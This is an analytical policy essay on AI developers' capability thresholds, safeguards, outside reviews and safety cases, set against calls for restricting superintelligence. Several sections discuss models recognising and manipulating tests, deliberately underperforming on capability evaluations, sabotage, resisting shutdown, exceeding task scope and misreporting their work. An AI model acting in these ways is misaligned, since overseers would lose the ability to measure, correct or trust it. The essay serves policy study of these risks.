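| Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintains or improves the protections it adopted in 2025 | Continuously |
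| OpenAI | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | Give people with modest resources enough help to add severe harm | Secures the model and makes a case that releasing it is acceptable | Before general release |

OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, at which it must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

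The companies are less consistent in how they handle the risk that a model will escape human control. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that Google DeepMind's framework covers misaligned models that might stop operators from shutting them down. OpenAI puts a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards in a research category, separate from the risks for which it sets thresholds. These promises are therefore weakest on loss of control, the fear behind most calls for a ban on superintelligence.

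A conditional promise also has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic at first relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", partly because fixed tests might miss new dangers. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the threshold or had the stronger safeguards in place.

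Under that rule, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, because an unsettled question counts against the developer. But the developer only has to show that the model lacks one particular ability, which is a much narrower claim than that the model is safe. A developer who can't show this can go ahead only after adding the safeguards.

### Two models that might have crossed the threshold

Anthropic applied the rule almost at once. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it added stronger protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. In one of its trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model had reached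 the threshold, but concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and made the model harder to steal. It did not apply these protections to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, because it could still rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold.

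OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it could. It added automated monitors for dangerous biology and procedures for suspending accounts, and released the agent on the day it announced the decision.

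In both cases a company took precautions against an unproven danger without giving anyone a veto over release. Tests that put the models near a threshold gave the companies some evidence of the danger, and the different treatment of Sonnet 4 shows that "we can't rule it out" need not apply to every model. The precautions also burdened the companies less than withholding the models would have.

This result was mild because Anthropic already had classifiers that it thought were good enough. If nobody had known how to build an adequate safeguard, the same uncertainty would have stopped the release. Cohen thinks that nobody currently knows how to build one for capable long-term planning agents, so a "cannot rule out" rule for them would work much like a ban on any agent that came near the threshold.

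Anthropic extended this reasoning to AI research in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but admitted on its policy page that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore took the even less burdensome precaution of publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

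### Anthropic's declaration in November 2026

The research threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic worries that such systems could improve so quickly that they would reach its other thresholds almost at once. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

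Twice the pace means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple both the computing power they use for training and the efficiency of their algorithms. Together these changes multiply a model's effective computing power by 9. At twice the pace, they would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year.

Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called an overall factor above two plausible. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast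 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same kind of analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

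*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more a year earlier. The wide range in the table is a weakness for a threshold set at exactly 2, because several reasonable readings of the same scores fall on each side of it.

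On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to its securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based the decision on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on anything "observed from current models". The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

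A threshold can count expected abilities without admitting unlimited speculation if those expectations are based on measurements. Anthropic was extending a trend that it had measured in its own models over the previous year, whereas someone who expects a weather model to become dangerous has no such trend to extend.

Anthropic also had a reason to deny that it had met the threshold, since admitting it would invite scrutiny. It had a reason to admit it as well, because a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research has sped up. Outsiders who had studied the data or read METR's findings were, if anything, more inclined than the company to think the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said they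 might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, work on much stronger security and publish reports for outside experts to review. Its industry recommendations are stricter and call for a strong argument that developers have not trained models with dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

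Anthropic says it can't follow those recommendations unilaterally, because less careful companies would then set the pace. It promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Neither condition is likely to be met while several companies are racing and none can show such measures.

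In 2025 Anthropic had to put its safeguards in place before releasing Opus 4. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached a more alarming threshold, and its policy let it continue while it worked on the safeguards. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down in September. Continuing while calling for an industry-wide slowdown is consistent with the company's view that a pause by one developer might do more harm than good, but it greatly weakens the promise to put safeguards in place first.

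### Thresholds that come too late

A capability threshold protects no one if a model crosses it unnoticed, or if developers notice too late to act. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by testing early. Its tests were meant to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal pace in Anthropic's example, a factor of 9 a year, and about five months at twice that pace. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, so at the faster pace a model could use up the buffer between reports.

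Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It had been unable to establish one through its tests in one area, and it thought the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. It now informally estimates how much further a model's abilities are likely to improve.

The research threshold may also come later than one would expect from the number 2. Cotra points out that algorithms are only one source of progress. In the example above, if computing power still triples each year, reaching 81 requires algorithms to improve by a factor of 27, three times their normal rate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. On a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, they need about nine times as much effective labour to improve algorithms three times as fast. Cotra guesses that Anthropic would now need about ten times as much, since good ideas get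 harder to find.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But if Cotra is even roughly right, a company that reaches this threshold has already automated much of its research. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

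The usual reply is to set the threshold earlier. Anthropic can act on expected progress for this reason, and its policy suggests adding thresholds that are easier to measure and that trigger milder safeguards. An early threshold will produce some false alarms, as may have happened with Opus 4. These are tolerable when the safeguard is a classifier, but would be much harder to justify if it were a two-year halt.

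Setting an early threshold also requires forecasting how fast abilities will grow, and recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. A developer who had planned its safeguards around that forecast would probably have been late. Capabilities relevant to AI R&D also "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic.

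### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. The company also writes the thresholds and can revise them. In 2024 it decided that the ability to replicate autonomously would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards, because it had come to think the original level was too low. It revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

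Such changes can be honest. The July revision excluded a case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress doesn't accelerate. That exclusion is sensible if the concern is runaway self-improvement. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse when the company changing the threshold is also the one that would have to pay for the safeguards.

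Singhal objects more broadly that the companies' frameworks define safety by limits the companies set themselves. An international standard instead defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where what is tolerable depends on society's values. A company could follow its framework fully and still impose a risk that the public would refuse. In Singhal's view, laws that make companies publish and obey their own frameworks reinforce this arrangement, because the companies still decide which risks to accept.

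Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which at least makes it easier to catch a company that breaks or quietly weakens its own rules.

Outside reviewers have already found mistakes. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 mostly presented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse in its questions to reveal much about the overall risk.

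Reviewers still depend on the company's cooperation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions. It reported that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment for such work, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but readers still cannot check much of it themselves.

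A regulator with the power to demand documents could see the evidence without publishing it. Drug companies, for example, show regulators manufacturing secrets that they keep from competitors. But few officials could yet assess the evidence as well as METR, and even Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how to interpret it.

### Models that suspect a test

A conditional promise depends on the test that triggers it, and Cohen fears that a capable model may recognise the test. Anthropic expects that it will still be able to argue that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it makes no guarantee about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Some tests check how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions, and these will understate the risk if the model behaves better when it suspects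 a test.

How much too reassuring depends on a number that a test can't provide, which is how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and, as the worst case, misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect one and never when it does. It would misbehave in 4% of the test cases. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 10% of them, so the test would understate the problem by a factor of 2.5. If it suspected a test in only 10% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 90% of them, and the test would understate the problem more than twentyfold. (A real model might suspect a test without changing its behaviour at all.)

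Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable than tests of behaviour. A model can't fake a skill that it lacks, so a high score is good evidence even if the model detects that it is being tested. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model might have failed on purpose. Testers can make deliberate failure harder to keep up by training a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the dangerous task, though they can't be certain that the training worked.

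Developers can also learn from what models do outside tests. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. Ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although a very capable one might infer that the logs serve the same purpose as a test. In its policy, Anthropic already tells those assessing the research threshold to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence.

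The rule that Anthropic used for Opus 4 offers another answer. If testers can't trust a low score, the developer can't show that the model is far from the threshold, and the safeguards apply. Having to apply safeguards because a test is unreliable gives the developer a reason to find a better one. But if every new model can detect tests and no developer can ever trust a low score, every model will count as dangerous, and the threshold will no longer separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. To prevent that, a rule would have to specify what evidence of deliberate failure is enough to set a score aside.

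### Abilities that no system has yet

MIRI's researchers make claims about machines far more capable than any that exist, and nobody can test those claims directly. A simple promise to add a safeguard once a capability is measured would require no action on their argument until somebody builds such a machine. They would answer that by then the machine could stop anyone from adding the safeguard.

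A legislature can partly answer this objection by tying safeguards to an earlier ability. If superintelligence is likely to come from AI that improves AI, the legislature could require safeguards when AI begins to take over AI research. Anthropic's research threshold works this way, although the company can't or won't promise to stop there. The critic then has to explain why the earlier ability leads to the later one and how long that would take. Otherwise, a critic could pick an ability as common as writing computer code and demand that every developer stop today.

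In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a method for checking whether the people who decide to deploy an AI system understand it well enough. They tried it on an imaginary robot company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that claims need to rest on facts in both cases, but that the facts bear on them differently. People can measure the system itself when uncertainty is low, but when it is very high they may have to rely on structural and theoretical arguments, which need their own support.

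This fairly describes how physicists handled the Large Hadron Collider, where nobody could measure a stable black hole but theory linked it to stars that astronomers could see. It doesn't show whether the argument about superintelligence is sound. Barrett and colleagues were trying out their own method for laying out an argument, and such a method can be useful even if the argument is wrong.

Theory can still be used to make predictions about existing systems. If capable AI tends to seek power almost regardless of its goal, more capable models should, other things being equal, try more often to get access their tasks don't require. Researchers could look for that trend across several generations of models. A clear trend would support a stricter threshold for the next generation. Finding no trend would weaken the case for a stricter threshold, though not by much if the later models had also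 become better at recognising tests.

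## What may a claim that passes these tests require, and what would end the requirement?

A legislature should take a critic's claim seriously if it describes a catastrophe that is plausible enough to count, gives a mechanism that people can check, and names an ability that testers have already found in an AI system. Taking the claim seriously could mean anything from paying for a study to banning a technology.

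People sometimes hear a modest request as an extreme one. Price gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues warned managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather in the forecast, they argued for hours that the shuttle shouldn't fly, and Thiokol at first recommended a delay. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol gave in, and the seals failed in the cold.

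The engineers had a mechanism and evidence for it. They wanted only a delay until the weather warmed, but the manager answered as if they had claimed a veto.

### A scale of responses

Some responses to a danger from AI are far more burdensome than others, and it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence for the more burdensome ones. A legislature might match evidence to responses roughly as follows.

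| Response | Example | Evidence that could justify it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying whether models recognise staged tests | A plausible mechanism, even a vague one | An answer, or the end of the budget |
| Monitoring | Making companies report serious incidents | A mechanism whose early steps people could observe | Good evidence that the early steps don't lead to the later ones |
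| Safeguards | Blocking a model's help with weapons | Tests that can't rule out a dangerous ability | Tests that do rule it out |
| Delayed release | Holding back a model that exceeds its permissions | Dangerous behaviour in tests, with no adequate safeguard | A change that fixes the behaviour |
| Prohibition | Banning the development of superintelligence | A substantial risk that the weaker responses wouldn't remove | Proof of safety to a stated standard |

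The break-even probability shows why more demanding measures should need stronger evidence. Suppose a research programme removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and the $1 billion it costs could have saved 100 lives elsewhere. The programme is expected to save more than 100 lives if the catastrophe has a probability above 1 in 800,000. For the delay that leads to a million deaths and halves the risk, the break-even probability was 1 in 4,000.

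Each response also has to do better than less drastic ones. Suppose the risk is 1% and a ban would cause 62 million deaths. If safeguards would remove 90% of the risk, a ban could remove only the remaining 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 8 million lives, fewer than the ban would take. If safeguards would remove only 10% of the risk, a ban could save an expected 72 million more lives, which exceeds the deaths it would cause. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to show that weaker measures would fail, as Cohen tries to do by arguing that nobody can safely test a capable long-term planning agent.

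A longer pause can also require more evidence. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules for a hypothetical US government project that has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. They might then have an hour to justify the halt to the teams that monitor risk and compliance. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run.

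Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. Under such a rule, even the most junior engineer can pause work, but only briefly. Hastings-Woodhouse grants that a saboteur could misuse this power, so longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

A government can also prepare for stronger responses before it needs them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up government. They think some policies would reduce the risk without slowing innovation much, so a legislature can adopt those before deciding how large the risk is.

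### What makes a response extraordinary?

Cost isn't the only reason to demand more evidence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They think an intervention is more extraordinary if it does any of the following:

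1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has happened. This is worse if a less restrictive measure would work.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider pre-release testing under voluntary agreements with companies fairly mild, and they call American chip export controls modest. A licensing system that let the government decide which models anyone may release would be far more drastic.

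Their second feature fits misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a weapon, a restriction on the chatbot's developer burdens someone other than the culprit. If an AI system escapes and does harm by itself, its developer is the obvious party to restrict. A ban on superintelligence that a parliament passes in the ordinary way would therefore have mainly the first feature. (A worldwide system for tracking chips, which MIRI's researchers want, would also burden many people who have nothing to do with superintelligence.)

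Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would limit open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. If the advocates can't say where they would stop, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to demand more restrictions as AI improves.

The historical cases in the essay give mixed support to the prediction. Restrictions shrank in two of them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and the executive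 later rolled those restrictions back. The third case supports the prediction better, because the FBI's surveillance powers expanded after terrorists began using dynamite.

### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, than restrict access to powerful AI. They think restrictions can delay access by a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models soon catch up with the best systems. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could also defeat the restrictions all at once.

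The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses computer security as its main example. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools ended up making software safer. The change was disruptive, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. For biological weapons, the essay suggests better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances, which would both help whether or not a terrorist used AI.

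In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort such measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect if superintelligence is a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | Supporting a free press and fair labour markets | Helpful |
| Building capacity | Funding research on risks, hiring technical experts in government | Helpful |
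| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helpful |
| Spreading AI widely | Promoting competition and open models | Possibly harmful |

The first three groups need little evidence about extinction, because even someone who thinks the risk is tiny could support them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The fourth group may fail that test, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course, but that might be impossible because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

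Resilience also assumes that somebody survives to recover. Defences that work against ordinary attackers may do little against a much stronger one. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, makes this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would resemble Mossad, and that the priority should therefore be to avoid creating an AI that wants to harm people.

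Even for the dangers it suits, resilience requires work from legislators, government agencies, hospitals, power companies and many others. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of coordination and has done little so far. They suspect this is one reason restricting a few AI companies looks so attractive.

### Two different defaults

If a danger is too serious for resilience to handle and the evidence is unclear, somebody still has to bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call this burden "asymmetric" and explain that they leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, since nobody uses a low estimate to justify a restriction. If anyone did, Narayanan and Kapoor would examine it just as closely.

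Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would be the worse mistake. He thinks even experts have to consider honestly how likely they are to be wrong.

Both arguments put the burden on whoever might make the worse mistake, but they start from different defaults. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people may build what they like until a government can justify stopping them, while Price assumes that a warning from leading scientists stands until somebody has very good reasons to set it aside. More facts about AI might make the choice of default matter less, but they can't show which default is right.

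Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a liberal principle against restrictions that people could reasonably reject, but their opponents can appeal to it too. A person who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could reasonably reject a company's decision to build it, and could not opt out of the risk. The principle supports a presumption in favour of building only if building mainly affects people who have agreed to it.

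In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Price wants people to keep discussing the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to heavy restrictions. A legislature could require strong reasons both for refusing to investigate a danger and for banning anything. The choice of default matters most for decisions between those two, for example when tests are ambiguous and a company wants to release a model anyway.

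Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is a "speculative" risk. The earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines a risk as speculative if it may really be zero and research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because the risk depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

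The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction is incoherent. A fact that nobody outside Beijing knows, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of the uncertainty about nuclear war. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but only by degree.

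The group adds that it would be a mistake to neglect speculative risks even if people could tell which risks were speculative. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the coronavirus. The "growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the "base-raters" noted that the world seldom changes so quickly. The growthers were right. A sceptic could answer with a false alarm, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, which the group itself suggests. The lesson of the pandemic, which Alexander also drew, is that uncertainty isn't evidence of safety.

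That is a good point, but it doesn't fairly describe what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They would treat AI much as the astronomers treated YR4. But people may have to build a very capable AI system to find out how it behaves, whereas astronomers can observe an asteroid without making an impact more likely.

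### The black hole challenge

Almost everyone in this debate supports some research, which makes it look like a safe compromise, but it is unclear when the research should stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, points out that anyone who lacks important facts can either decide without them or spend more time and money finding out. Usually, making a decision eventually matters more than knowing a little more. But if the possible harm is the end of humanity, nothing seems to matter more than making sure, and the danger then absorbs every available resource, like a black hole.

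Steel's efficiency test doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine how much safety people should aim for. They could choose the most efficient precautions and still use up all their resources.

Munthe asked why people who worry about extinction aren't all attending Mass, since hell would also be an unlimited harm. Olle Haggstrom answered that the evidence for hell is much poorer than the evidence for risks of extinction, and that he and most of his allies want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe replied that Haggstrom needs to justify drawing the line at one level of evidence rather than another. He also needs to justify moderation, Munthe argued, because people who think extinction is uniquely terrible shouldn't be satisfied with a moderate effort to prevent it.

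Moderation is justified partly because research has diminishing returns. Suppose a new system has a 1% risk of killing eight billion people, each year of research halves the remaining risk, and each year of waiting results in a million deaths. The first year of research saves an expected 40 million lives, the sixth saves 1.25 million, and the seventh saves only 625,000, so the research should stop after six years. If extinction would mean the loss of 10²⁰ lives, the research should stop after 39 years, and only an infinite loss would justify waiting forever.

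The calculation depends on how fast research reduces the risk, which nobody knows for AI. Munthe thinks this kind of reasoning can show that some missing facts don't matter but leaves most cases undecided. Munthe offers two other ways to limit the "price of precaution".

The first is to look for an option that is good enough. There might be ten options, ranging from using a technology at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If one in the middle is good enough, choosing an option with less research is irresponsible, and choosing one with more is much harder to justify. How much research is reasonable also depends on what people already have. Patients with no treatment should accept a less thoroughly tested drug than patients who have a decent one.

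"Good enough" is hard to define. If the definition depends on the stakes, then only the most extreme effort is good enough to prevent extinction, and the black hole problem returns. Munthe therefore wants an absolute limit, so that people don't have to close public services or give up clean drinking water to prepare an escape from meteorites. But Munthe has no general account of where that limit lies.

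Munthe's second suggestion is to set the end points and exit points before starting. Fixed limits help with two common weaknesses. People are reluctant to begin a vague project with no end in sight, and once they have begun an ambitious one, they keep finding reasons to continue. The limits can be a little arbitrary, because they only have to work reasonably well. Munthe finds this suggestion slightly more promising, and it is easier to write into a law.

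A legislature could, for example, delay a class of AI systems for three years while researchers look for a reliable way to detect models that hide their abilities. Developers could use such a method to apply for approval, but if none were found, the delay would end after three years unless the legislature voted to renew it. A date alone would be a poor way to end the delay, because a developer could wait for it to pass.

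### How a safety case deals with doubt

A developer who wants to end a restriction by showing that a system is safe could use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Many dangerous industries use safety cases, and the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965.

A safety case doesn't have to refute every objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers handle them by logging hazards and assigning actions to deal with each one. If they can't remove a hazard, they try to make it less likely or less harmful. Some risk always remains, and a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or pay for more work.

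Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The training data is too large for its developers to remove all the dangerous information. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some will get through, so they can also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk.

A critic who thinks of a forty-first disaster scenario could get it into the log, and the developer would have to respond. But the developer could answer that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, which an unrestricted veto would never allow.

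British regulators require developers to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to have infinite severity, and think this rule eases the problem. It does so only if somebody first puts a finite value on the loss. Otherwise developers could never stop, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, and the rule would lead into Munthe's black hole.

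It also matters who decides how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers should all have a say, but in practice, an AI company that releases a model has accepted the remaining risk for everyone.

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Researchers usually write a safety case for a finished model, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests haven't shown it doing anything dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing how it copes with bird strikes is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already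 made.

This criticism is more serious if models can recognise tests, because a case that consists mostly of test results would then have little support. A record of how the developer trained the model would add a different kind of evidence. It would probably add less than a similar record does for an engine, because engineers choose the shape of every blade, while AI developers don't choose most of what a model learns.

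Objections also need a reader who isn't eager to dismiss them. Some researchers propose that reviewers compare the safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together.

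Hastings-Woodhouse would borrow a procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees can formally dispute a technical decision. A panel of three, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the dispute, and the employee can appeal. For an AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse adds a representative who could argue the employee's case to keep the employee anonymous. The panel has to try to resolve the disagreement, not merely record it.

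### When nobody can write the case

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before the main training, after it, before staff start to use the model, and whenever the model gets access to more data, systems or computing power. Like safety cases for American nuclear plants, each would include an emergency plan to use if it turned out to be wrong. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

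But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that nobody knows how long the necessary research will take. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary".

The board would have to state in advance what would satisfy such a requirement to keep it from becoming a veto. The US nuclear regulator, for example, asks reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set similar limits for AI and says developers might try to meet them by thoroughly understanding a model's internal workings or by proving mathematically that it is safe. But if the research made no progress for ten years, the developer would be no better off than under a veto, which is a reason to give such a pause one of Munthe's exit points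 too.

### Who decides that the answer is good enough?

OpenAI delayed a release in September 2026 without waiting for a law. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its task and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

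The company said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a very different restriction, which would end only with broad scientific consensus and public support.

| | Ban until scientific consensus | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Development of a whole class of systems | Release of one model |
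| Evidence for it | Mostly arguments about systems that don't exist yet | Tests of the model itself |
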